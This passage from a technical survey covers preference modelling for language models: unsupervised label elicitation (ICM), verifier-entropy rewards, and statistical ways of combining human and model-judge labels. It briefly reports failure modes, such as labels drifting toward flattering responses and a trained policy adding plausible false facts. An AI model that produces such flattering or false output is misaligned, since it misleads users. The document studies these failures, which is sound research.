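The policy is trained to increase its lead over the previous policy, and the preference model is trained to reduce that lead. Suppose two preference models fit the labels. Policy A would gain 1.2 points under the first model and lose 0.3 under the second, while policy B would gain 0.4 under the first and 0.3 under the second. Policy A has the higher average, but the method selects policy B because its worst result is better.

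Under this rule, the best worst-case lead is never negative, because the policy can always stay as it is, which gives a lead of zero under every preference model. If the true scores belong to the set $\mathcal{R}_k$, the new policy is therefore at least as good as the old one.

Each round also collects new labels. A second policy writes responses that differ from the main policy's in ways that earlier comparisons have not covered. A labeller compares one response from each policy, and the resulting label narrows the set of plausible preference models.

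Jia proves a limit on regret, which is the total amount by which the policies fall short of the best possible policy over $K$ rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is at most

$$\kappa\, d\, \sqrt{K}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ grows with the largest possible difference between two scores. If scores can differ by up to 5, $\kappa$ is about 150. The average shortfall per round is then at most $\kappa d/\sqrt{K}$, which shrinks as labels accumulate. No method can do much better in general, since the paper also proves a lower bound of order $d\sqrt{K}$.

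The proof makes strong assumptions. The true score must have a limited range and be a weighted sum of fixed, known features, as in the compositional models of Go and colleagues. The labels must come from those true scores through the Bradley–Terry formula, so all labellers share one scale of preference and any mistakes are random in the way the formula predicts. A labeller with a consistent bias would violate this assumption, and the true scores could then fall outside the set. The theorem also requires an exact solution to the game, whereas the practical version alternates small training steps for the two models.

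Even if all the assumptions held, the guarantee would have little bearing on the experiments. Their preference model is a weighted sum of the outputs of a frozen language model. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 4,096 such features, so $d^2$ is about 17 million. The bound on the average shortfall is informative only with well over $d^2$ labels, and the experiments used 9,600 (300 rounds of 32 comparisons).

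The case for the method therefore rests on its results. A supervised Llama 2 model averaged 48.4 percent on five benchmarks. Further training with ordinary online DPO raised the average to 50.8 percent, while the new method raised it to 57.1. A version that scores each word fragment separately reached 57.6. With Qwen2, the four averages were 63.6, 67.2, 71.8 and 72.4. These are large gains, but all five benchmarks test knowledge or reasoning on questions with known answers, so they do not show whether people would prefer the responses.

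The policy writes the responses and GPT-4 labels them, so the policy does not judge itself, despite the word "bootstrapping" in the title. The experiments therefore used no new human comparisons. Human input came through the supervised training of the starting models and whatever had shaped GPT-4's preferences. If the theorem applied, it would imply progress towards what GPT-4 prefers. The labels were also essential, since the preference model failed to learn effectively when Jia gave it no incentive to fit them.

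## Finding labels that cohere, without human examples

In a self-rewarding loop, a language model scores each response separately, and its scores for different prompts need not fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) instead labels a whole dataset together. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to the model itself, without using human labels or a stronger model.

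ICM normally works on a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Wen and colleagues argue that such a model has already learned concepts like truthfulness and helpfulness from its training text. Developers then only have to get the model to apply them, which researchers call elicitation.

### Scoring a set of labels

Each item in the dataset is a claim to be marked True or False, such as "response A is more helpful and harmless than response B". Each pair of responses gives two claims, one for each order.

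The main part of the score, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. For each claim $x_i$, the researchers put every other claim and its label into the model's context and read off the probability of the label $y_i$. They add up the logarithms over the whole set $D$:

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big)$$

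The sum is high when all the labels follow one rule that the model recognizes. A penalty $\mathcal{I}(D)$ then counts contradictions between labels, and the search tries to maximize

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The researchers write the rules for contradictions by hand and keep them simple. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem cannot both be correct if their final answers differ, and A cannot be better than B while B is better than A.

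An example with two prompts shows why the penalty matters. The first prompt has responses A and B, the second has C and D, and A and C are the better responses. This gives four claims: A beats B, B beats A, C beats D, and D beats C. The two claims about each pair should get opposite labels. The probabilities in the table are invented, and $\alpha$ is 1. The penalty counts each contradictory pair twice because the formula compares the two claims in both orders.

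| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label, given the others | $\mathcal{P}$ | Penalty | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True, True, True | 0.9 | −0.42 | 4 | −4.42 |
| True, False, True, False (A and C better) | 0.8 | −0.89 | 0 | −0.89 |
| False, True, False, True (B and D better) | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| True, False, False, True (A and D better) | 0.4 | −3.67 | 0 | −3.67 |

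Without the penalty, the first row scores highest, because a language model given a run of identical labels predicts another one. The penalty rules out the first row but does not distinguish among the other three, which contain no contradictions. The second row scores higher than the third, where every preference is reversed, only because of the model's own judgement of which responses are better.

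The penalty has less effect when $\alpha$ is large. Wen and colleagues started with $\alpha = 50$, and at that value the first row would again score higher, at −25.1 compared with −44.6. They found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions, so they added a step that looks for contradictory labels and tries the consistent alternatives. When they removed the consistency rules, the search nearly always gave every claim the same label on Alpaca, a preference dataset.

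### Searching from eight random labels

With 2,000 claims there are $2^{2000}$ possible sets of labels, far too many to check. The search therefore builds up a set gradually:

1. Pick about eight claims and label them at random.
2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label. Give priority to unlabelled claims that are related to a labelled one, such as the reverse order of the same pair.
3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more likely, with the current labels as context.
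4. Look for contradictions and try to repair them.
5. Keep the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

Occasionally accepting a change that lowers the score helps the search escape from a set of labels that no single change would improve. The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls slowly, so the search accepts such changes less often as it proceeds. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82 percent chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 21 percent chance at the thousandth.

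With no initial labels, the model lacked context for the task and did little better than chance. Labelling everything at the start usually trapped the search in a poor solution. Even when all eight initial labels were wrong, accuracy in a test on factual questions fell only moderately, because the search can return to earlier labels and correct them.

### Results on three benchmarks and one superhuman task

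Wen and colleagues tested the method on three standard datasets. TruthfulQA contains true and false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the task was to judge whether a given solution was correct. Alpaca is the only one about preferences, and the task was to judge which of two responses was more helpful and harmless.

They added the task of identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, at which language models are much better than people. Five annotators got 60 percent right on 100 test pairs. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models trained on different labels. The GPT-4o labels are majority votes over ten attempts.

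| Accuracy (%) | No labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Dataset's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 48 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Author's gender | about 65 | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 |

ICM reached 80 percent accuracy in identifying an author's gender, about the same as training on the true answers. Human labels would have been a poor substitute, since the annotators were right on only 53.8 percent of the 48 examples they labelled for training. Coherence is the better source of labels when the model can recognize the correct answer and people cannot.

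The Alpaca result is more directly relevant to preference models. ICM's labels beat the human ones by 2.5 points, but each human training label came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority choice of four. ICM's labels therefore did better than noisy human labels at predicting less noisy ones. With 933 test pairs, chance could also account for some of the difference.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) later applied ICM to moral questions. Its labels agreed with at least 81 percent of a sample of crowdsourced moral judgements for each of four models, and training on them worked about as well as training on human labels. ICM did worst at judging which of two experiences was more pleasant. On that task, accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose only from 52 to 60 percent, compared with a rise from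 65 to 86 percent on everyday questions of right and wrong. This weakness matters here because preference labels also compare two options by degree.

### How much the search contributes

Some of the improvement in the table has simpler causes than coherence. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave Llama models a few examples with random labels. This alone closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example brought the model within a point of what it achieved with real labels. The model apparently needed to see the task's format more than to learn what people prefer.

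They also tried bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions from one round serve as examples for the next. Bootstrapping with consistency rules closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap without any search for mutual predictability. It also took much less computation, because ICM rechecks every earlier label at each step, so its total work grows with the square of the dataset's size. With a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end chips, ICM took hours to label 256 claims, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

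A more serious problem with the TruthfulQA result is that the true labels leaked into a method that was supposed to work without them. The method's consistency rule required answers to the same question to share a label whenever their true labels matched. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that does not host its national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule forced all of these to have the same label, so a model that labelled London correctly could get the others right even if it would have mislabelled them on their own.

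Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the Alpaca result with the published code. Label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled 256 claims. A developer would need correct labels to know when accuracy had peaked, which is when stopping the search would have helped.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) reports a similar decline with a related method that repeatedly rewrites each answer in light of the others. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model started at 24.9 percent on school mathematics. The best round of each run averaged 45.9 percent, but the score after 40 rounds was 35.6 percent. This is a form of overoptimization, with coherence as the proxy. The paper attributes the gains to supervision already in the pretrained model, which has learned from human text which answers tend to go together.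 Its theoretical guarantees are stronger when the model's expectations are closer to the process that produced the true answers.

Human labels can add information that the model does not have. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on the true labels gained roughly another ten points. The unsupervised methods they tested gained less, and in most cases nothing. They did not run ICM at that size, but like those methods, it draws on information already in the model.

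### Training a Claude assistant

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train chatbots. Thousands of conversations don't fit in a model's context, so the researchers developed a version that uses fine-tuning. The model first labels every pair, and where two labels conflict, the researchers keep the one the model is more confident in. They then divide the data into parts, train a copy of the model on all but one part, use it to relabel the part left out, and repeat.

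They applied ICM to 5,000 unlabelled pairs with Claude 4 Sonnet and trained a preference model on the resulting labels. An assistant trained with this preference model did better on chat and safety than its counterpart trained with human labels, but worse on mathematics and coding.

The preference models differed in a similar way. The unsupervised model averaged 79 percent on RewardBench, 6 percent higher than a model trained on 512 human labels but lower than one trained on 5,000. On two difficult sets of chat and mathematics comparisons, the model trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66 percent, while most of the others scored close to chance. Wen and colleagues expect this pattern, because coherence cannot give the model mathematical ability it lacks.

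Even at $10 each, 5,000 human labels would cost $50,000, which is little for a company training a leading model. Saving money is therefore a weaker reason to use ICM than the need to label comparisons that people cannot judge well.

People still shaped the result. In an earlier version of the experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers chose the qualities that counted by asking which response was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They also wrote the consistency rules and took the response pairs from data that Anthropic had collected to train its commercial models. The preference model behind the public Claude 3.5 Sonnet then graded the assistants, and the unsupervised one scored higher in 60 percent of comparisons. That figure measures how well the assistant met Anthropic's existing standard, which human judgements had presumably helped to set.

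Wen and colleagues would still keep people involved. They suggest combining ICM with written principles like those of Constitutional AI. People would write each principle, ICM would label which response follows it better, and people would check that the model had understood the principle as they meant it.

### A preference for poems about the sun

To test the method's limits, Wen and colleagues imagined somebody who loves poems about the sun, a preference that no model could guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers used prompts and filters to ensure that exactly one poem in each pair, always the preferred one, contained the word "sun". They then asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model which poem was better, without mentioning the sun.

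ICM did no better than random guessing. Anthropic accepts in its summary of the research that "there is no way for our algorithm to discover that preference".

More data or a better search would not have helped. Labels that always favour sun poems would be perfectly consistent, and a model could easily predict each one from the others, but the same is true of labels that always favour rhyming poems or shorter ones. Coherence is therefore not enough to identify the rule the person has in mind, and the search ends up with whichever rule the model already associates with good poetry. A few human choices would be enough to identify it. Someone choosing at random would pick the sun poem in all of ten pairs only about one time in a thousand.

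The method can also miss the preferences of a majority. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while 17.5 percent choose each of four combinations of other sauces. Mayonnaise is not the most popular choice for either food, but anyone who has it on one has it on the other. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers, and a search for coherence would return the taste of a minority. This might do no harm with factual questions, but a preference model is supposed to represent people whose tastes differ.

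### Distractions, imbalance and questions without answers

Poems about the sun are an artificial case, but real data can also contain patterns that a model picks up more readily than the quality a developer wants. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on data of this kind. Because of ICM's cost, they instead tested bootstrapping, which had produced labels of similar accuracy on ordinary datasets.

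They also tested probes of the model's internal activations. One, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations along which a claim and its negation get confident, opposite scores. They trained another on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping that what it learned about truth would carry over to harder questions.

In the first test, the methods chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. The researchers added a sentence saying that a professor favoured one of the two answers, picked at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Stylistic distractions had less effect, with most methods losing less than five points to unusual punctuation and less than two to a change of tense. In preference data, a user's stated opinion could have the same effect as the professor's and produce labels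 that favour flattering responses.

Naming a property in the question did not reliably make the labels track it. When the question was whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions combined many probes. When the question was whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched general toxicity at least as well as they matched explicitness. Bootstrapping avoided this second mistake but not the first.

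The second test, on rare failures, required the methods to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, given training data in which 99 or 100 percent of the sequences were safe. The score was how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance. Only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded 0.75, scoring 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work by the same team, notes that performance was already low with balanced data, partly because the methods picked up on features such as length.

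On mathematics problems, the effect of imbalance on two of the probes depended on its direction. They did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, and worse when every one was right. Developers who use these methods do not know the true labels, so they cannot tell which case they are in.

The third test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. The researchers measured the share of the total variance in scores that came from the mathematics. This share is 50 percent when the scores for both kinds of claim have the same average and variance, and 80 percent when the variance for mathematics is four times as large. Every unsupervised method stayed below 60 percent, including some that judged the mathematics well. Bootstrapping eventually marked all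 the politically liberal answers as correct.

This last failure is the most worrying for preference modelling, where many comparisons are closer to political opinions than to arithmetic. A preference model trained on such labels would learn one side of a real disagreement as if it were a fact. The developer might not notice, because the labels would be coherent and the model confident. Canavan and colleagues found that combining several probes, or adding some easy labelled examples, helped in some cases but did not reliably solve any of the three problems.

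ICM could in principle do better than its stand-in, but there is little reason to expect it to avoid the same mistakes. It searches harder for labels that follow a single rule, and a model can very consistently label by political leaning.

### Using another model's probabilities as the reward

Other methods calculate a reward directly from a model's probabilities, without labels. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes two common ways to do this with the policy alone. One rewards the policy for being certain of its answer, and the other rewards answers that agree with most of its other attempts. Like other self-rewarding methods, both can reinforce the policy's consistent mistakes, and the second works only when answers are short enough to match.

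Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, take the reward from a second model, which they call the verifier. It does not write a verdict or compare responses. The method measures how predictable the verifier finds the policy's response, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the simplest version, a response $y$ with tokens $z_1, \dots, z_S$ gets the reward

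$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \log \pi_{\text{ver}}(z_s \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_{s-1})$$

In one example, a thoughtful answer had an average reward of −0.6 and an empty one −3.4. These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.03. The main experiments gave each token its own reward, so that training could discourage the words to which the verifier assigned low probability.

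The mathematics shows what this reward teaches. If the reward is the total log-probability of the response, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] = -H(\pi) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ver}}\big)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its responses are. Raising the reward makes the policy more like the verifier and also less varied. Taken to the limit, the policy would give only the verifier's single most likely response to each prompt. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can hold this back, but the reported training settings put its strength at zero. The method is therefore close to imitation of a better model, which Sharma and colleagues found to be a strong alternative to learning from its comparisons.

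Gorbett and Shirazi trained small policies, mostly with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, on prompts from UltraFeedback and ignored its preference labels. The verifier was a Gemma model that Google had already tuned to follow instructions, so the method needed no new human labels but still benefited from earlier training. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results. The trained policies beat the models they started from in 52.5 to 71.4 percent of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

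Part of that gain did not depend on the verifier's knowledge. When the researchers replaced the verifier with a model with random weights, one policy still beat its starting point 55.8 percent of the time. With real verifiers, the same policy won about 59 to 70 percent of the time, generally more often when the verifier was more capable.

The direct comparison does not support the paper's further claim that the method matches DPO on an OLMo model. The policy trained with the verifier won only 44.0 percent of the time against the version trained on preference data. The two were closer when the judges compared each with a third model, winning 36.2 and 37.6 percent of the time. The preference labels evidently contributed something that the verifier's probabilities did not.

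A response can be predictable without being true. Asked for the capital of Australia, an untrained Qwen model correctly answered Canberra and stopped. After training, it added that Canberra is the country's largest city, has more than 3 million people and lies on the northern coast. All three additions are false, but they read like an ordinary description of a capital. The reward can also penalize a good but unusual response, such as an original joke, because the verifier would not have predicted it.

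## Combining a few human labels with many model labels

A few human choices would have revealed the preference for poems about the sun, which coherence could not. A developer with a cheap judge and a small budget for human labels has to decide how to use those labels. Adding them to the model labels may not help, as Lee and colleagues found with summaries. They are more useful for measuring how the judge differs from people, deciding the comparisons it is most likely to get wrong, or guiding it as it labels a much larger dataset.

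### Measuring the judge's bias

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new model's responses to an old model's. A language model judge compares 50,000 pairs of responses and picks the new model's in 70 percent of them. People and the judge both label another 500 pairs from the same source. On these, the judge picks the new model's response 70 percent of the time and people pick it 62 percent of the time. The judge overstates the new model's win rate by 8 points, so subtracting 8 from the 70 percent on the larger set gives a corrected estimate of 62 percent.

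The human labels alone would have given the same answer. The judge's labels help when the 500 pairs are slightly unrepresentative. If the judge had chosen A in 72 percent of them, compared with 70 percent of the large set, the small sample would seem to contain too many pairs that favour A, and the corrected estimate would be 70 − (72 − 62), or 60 percent.

Let $z$ be 1 if a person prefers A and 0 if not, and let $\hat z$ be the judge's answer. With $N$ pairs labelled by the judge alone and $n$ labelled by both, the estimate is

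$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat z_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(z_j - \hat z_j\big)$$

Survey statisticians have used this kind of correction since the 1970s, and its modern form is called prediction-powered inference. The corrected estimate is right on average whatever the size or direction of the judge's bias, as long as both sets of pairs are random samples from the same source.

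*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the simplest version, suppose the judge picks A in 86 percent of the pairs where people prefer A, and in 44 percent of the pairs where they don't. If it picks A 70 percent of the time overall, then people prefer A in (0.70 − 0.44)/(0.86 − 0.44), or about 62 percent, of pairs. Reusing error rates is risky because rates measured on one pair of models may be wrong for another.

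### How much the correction saves

The number of human labels saved depends on how closely the judge's answers follow the human ones. With $n$ human labels $z$ alone, the variance of the estimate is $\mathrm{Var}(z)/n$. If the judge has labelled a very large number of pairs, the variance of the corrected estimate is about $\mathrm{Var}(\hat z - z)/n$, where $\hat z$ is the judge's label.

Suppose people and the judge each prefer A half the time and agree on a share $a$ of pairs. Then $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ is 1/4. The difference $\hat z - z$ is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance is $1-a$. At 75 percent agreement the two variances are equal and the judge adds nothing, and below that the correction is worse than using the human labels alone.

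A better version gives the judge's answers less influence by multiplying them by a factor $\lambda$. The best factor leaves a variance of $\mathrm{Var}(z)(1-\rho^2)/n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of labels. Both choose A in a share $a/2$ of pairs, so their covariance is $a/2 - 1/4$. Dividing by the variance of 1/4 gives $\rho = 2a-1$. Each human label is therefore worth

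$$\frac{1}{1-(2a-1)^2}$$

labels without a judge. Under the same assumptions, the table shows the gain from each version and how many human comparisons would match the precision of the 400 suggested earlier for testing a finished model.

| Agreement (%) | Gain, full correction | Gain, best factor | Comparisons needed instead of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.83 | 1.19 | 336 |
| 75 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 300 |
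| 80 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 256 |
| 85 | 1.67 | 1.96 | 204 |
| 90 | 2.50 | 2.78 | 144 |

Lee and colleagues' best judge agreed with people on 69 to 78 percent of pairs, which would make each human label worth 1.2 to 1.5 human labels used alone. Disagreement among people also limits the gain. On the expert-labelled research reports, it caps a judge's agreement at 86 percent, and a judge that reached that cap would only roughly double the value of each human label.

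### Evaluating a model as good as the judge

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on the savings possible when evaluating a new model that may be better than the judge, which is where savings would be most welcome. Let $b$ be the share of the model's responses that deserve a positive score, and $a$ the share that the judge scores correctly. If $1/2 \le a \le b$, then $\rho^2 \le 1/2$, and an unbiased method can at most double the effective number of human labels, however many of the judge's scores it uses.

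The limit holds even when agreement is very high. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly, and a judge marks every wrong answer as wrong but also marks one right answer in nine as wrong. The judge is then correct 90 percent of the time. The formula for balanced labels gives a gain of 2.8, but the actual gain is only 1.8 because most of the answers have the same label. High agreement can even provide no information. If 95 percent of responses are safe and a judge marks a random 95 percent as safe, it will be right about 90 percent of the time by chance.

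The proof assumes that scores are either 0 or 1, that the human-labelled cases are a random sample, and that the method has no information about which kinds of prompt the judge handles well. Treating $a \le b$ as a sign that the judge is no better than the model also assumes that judging is about as hard as the task itself. Larger savings are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

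Many preference comparisons don't meet the theorem's condition. In the opening example, model A wins 62 percent of the time, so a judge with 75 percent agreement doesn't meet it. But the gain is still only about 1.26.

Dorner and colleagues rarely found gains above two in their experiments. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, such gains appeared only when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On chatbot comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge, the gain approached two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers helped a little. Judges have improved greatly since then, but so have the models they evaluate.

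### Correcting the training labels

The same idea can correct a training loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, adapt DPO in this way. Let $\ell(\pi; z)$ be the DPO loss of policy $\pi$ on a pair with label $z$. Their method minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\pi;\hat z_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\big[\ell(\pi;\hat z_j) - \ell(\pi; z_j)\big]$$

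The first part is ordinary training on the judge's labels. The second uses pairs that people have also labelled. The bracket is zero when the person and the judge agree and $-m$ when they disagree, where $m$ is the policy's score gap in favour of the judge's choice. Subtracting $-m$ adds $m$ to the loss, which pushes the policy towards the human choice.

The weight $w_j$ is needed when the human-labelled responses came from a different model than the judge-labelled ones. If the model that generated the judge-labelled responses is twice as likely as the other model to produce each response in a human-labelled pair, that pair gets a weight of 4. The researchers estimate these weights with a classifier that learns to tell the two models' responses apart.

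The method allows for bias of any size or form, such as favouring long answers, but it assumes that the human-labelled pairs reveal the bias that affects the rest. Both sets must have the same mix of prompts, and the human-labelled responses must cover the kinds found in the larger set. If people labelled only short answers, no weighting could show how the judge treats long ones. The guarantee also assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. A second method drops that last assumption and estimates directly how often people would prefer the policy's response to a reference model's.

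In the guarantee, the error from having few human labels depends on $\nu/n$, where $\nu$ is how often the judge's labels differ from people's and $n$ is the number of human labels. Halving $\nu$ therefore halves the number of human labels needed for the same bound.

The experiments used judges deliberately biased towards the first response, longer summaries or their own style. These judges agreed with the target labels only 63 to 67 percent of the time. The target labels, which stood in for human ones, came from a reward model for film reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other tasks. The table shows how often Haiku preferred a policy's summaries to the dataset's reference summaries, as the share of the 14,764 training prompts with target labels increased. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.1 points.

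| Target labels (%) | Simple mixture | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.1 | 69.5 |
| 10 | 67.9 | 73.4 |
| 20 | 71.8 | 74.6 |
| 30 | 72.5 | 76.3 |
| 100 | 81.6 | |

With the correction, about 1,500 target labels worked as well as about 4,400 did in a simple mixture. A GPT-6 model not used in training gave nearly the same result, 72.5 percent compared with 72.9. But the corrected policies remained well short of the policy trained entirely on target labels. With 20 percent target labels, the correction closed 29 to 55 percent of the gap across the three tasks.

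The second method was less reliable. It raised the win rate for summaries from 65.6 to 69.8 percent when Haiku was the judge, but barely changed it when GPT was. Adding a separate term for the target labels raised both win rates, though some of the improvement may have come from halving the effective penalty for moving away from the starting model, which the added term also did. Xia and colleagues trained one policy per setting, and no people took part. The results show that the correction can pull a policy towards a chosen set of preferences, but real annotators are noisier than a single model.

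### Sending doubtful pairs to people

Human labels on randomly chosen comparisons are necessary for measuring the model judge's bias, but many of them go to comparisons that the judge already gets right. Routing instead sends people the comparisons where their answer is most likely to change the label.

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) predicts how well a preference model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and model labels, then chooses the mixture with the best predicted performance. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), the experiments in *Hybrid Preferences* covered preference models and best-of-n sampling, but did not establish whether the gains carry over to training a policy.

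Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for mistakes in the judge's labels themselves:

1. A judge labels every pair, and a preference model trains on those labels.
2. The researchers rank the pairs by how strongly the preference model favours the judge's choice.
3. They keep the judge's labels at the top of the ranking. At the very bottom, where the preference model strongly favours the other response, they reverse the labels.
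4. People label the most doubtful of the remaining pairs.
5. A new preference model trains on the human labels and the most reliable model labels, and the process repeats.

The ranking works because a preference model learns the patterns that most labels share. A label that goes against those patterns is more likely to be a mistake.

On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and a set of Reddit summaries, the method produced labels about as accurate as full human labelling while using 6 to 7 percent of the human labels. HH-RLHF has roughly 170,000 pairs, so 6 to 7 percent would be 10,000 to 12,000 labels. Policies trained with DPO on the resulting data outperformed policies trained on all the human labels, perhaps because the method leaves out some noisy pairs.

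Human labels for 7 percent of the pairs can directly correct at most 7 percent of the model's labels. If the model got a fifth of all its labels wrong, most of the improvement would have to come from reversing or dropping suspicious labels and from what the preference model learns from the corrected pairs.

Human labels collected mainly on hard pairs can't go into the bias correction unweighted. Suppose a judge is wrong on 5 percent of the easiest nine-tenths of pairs and 40 percent of the rest. Its overall error rate is 8.5 percent, but a developer who checked only the hard pairs would find 40 percent. To target hard pairs and still correct for bias, the developer has to give every pair some chance of selection, record that chance and weight each label by the inverse of it. For example, a labelled pair that had a 2 percent chance of selection counts as 50 pairs.

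Choosing pairs by likely error also ignores whose preferences the labels represent. *Who Should We Listen to More?* instead allocates human labels among people with different preferences by the expected effect on their overall welfare, and uses a model to label the rest.

### People guiding a large-scale clean-up

Routing uses each human label to correct one pair, but a good label can also serve as an example for similar pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) used this idea to clean up 40 million public preference pairs.

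The first stage processed about a million pairs in eight rounds. Language models described each pair's task, how objective and controversial it was, and what a good response should contain. People then checked a portion of the pairs under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult other models but made the final decision themselves.

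After each round, the researchers tested a preference model trained on model labels against the human-labelled pairs. They then retrieved new pairs similar to these, with more for the pairs the model predicted poorly. If the model gave the human choice a probability $p$ of one half or less, they retrieved 8 similar pairs. Otherwise they retrieved $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so a probability of 0.6 led to 4 new pairs and one of 0.95 led to a single pair. Several language models labelled the new pairs after being shown similar human-labelled examples.

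The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. The researchers kept existing labels that the best preference model agreed with, and language models relabelled the others using human-labelled examples. A second preference model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided another check. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs that passed these checks averaged 85.8 percent on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8 percent.

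In experiments on the first round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points compared with filtering without those pairs. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs gave no improvement over the small starting set.

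But unaided people didn't do much better than the models. In a further experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. That gain may be due to chance, since the three sets of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points to begin with. The score rose to 72.1 when annotators had the model-written descriptions, and to 74.2 when they had the full protocol and its tools. Liu and colleagues also measured how often each kind of label agreed with human judgements. On objective questions, agreement was 75 percent for model labels, 81 percent for human labels and 93 percent for the combined process. On subjective questions, the figures were 63, 76 and 84 percent.

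These results strongly support giving annotators better information. They also show how models can shape labels that count as human, because language models wrote the first draft of the criteria that annotators applied. The researchers acknowledge that the protocol may miss minority preferences. About three-quarters of the pairs involved objective questions, which a search engine or a working program could settle. The researchers could not afford to run the strongest models of 2025 over the whole dataset, and today's model judges might need less guidance.

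### Weighting labels by confidence

Another approach uses human labels to train a small model, which labels everything else and gives more weight to the pairs it is sure about. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used labelling models with only 125 to 500 million parameters. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two responses' scores, the pair's weight in training is

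$$2\sigma(\Delta) - 1$$

A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a gap of 2 gives 0.76. The researchers also tried keeping only the most confident 30 or 40 percent of pairs. This often worked well, but the best cut-off varied between datasets, and a developer would not know it in advance. Weighting gave better results than either cut-off on every dataset in the comparison.

With human labels for 30 percent of the data, the method beat training on fully human-labelled data in seven of eight comparisons. The average score rose from 66.4 to 68.8 percent for an OPT policy and from 65.1 to 70.6 percent for a Qwen policy. In another test, human labels for 20 percent of the data were enough to match full human labelling, with scores of 70.3 and 69.7.

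This is surprising because the small models agreed with the human labels only 63 to 69 percent of the time. One explanation is that a model trained on tens of thousands of choices learns what they have in common and leaves out much of each annotator's inconsistency. The weights then reduce the influence of close comparisons, where human labels are noisiest.

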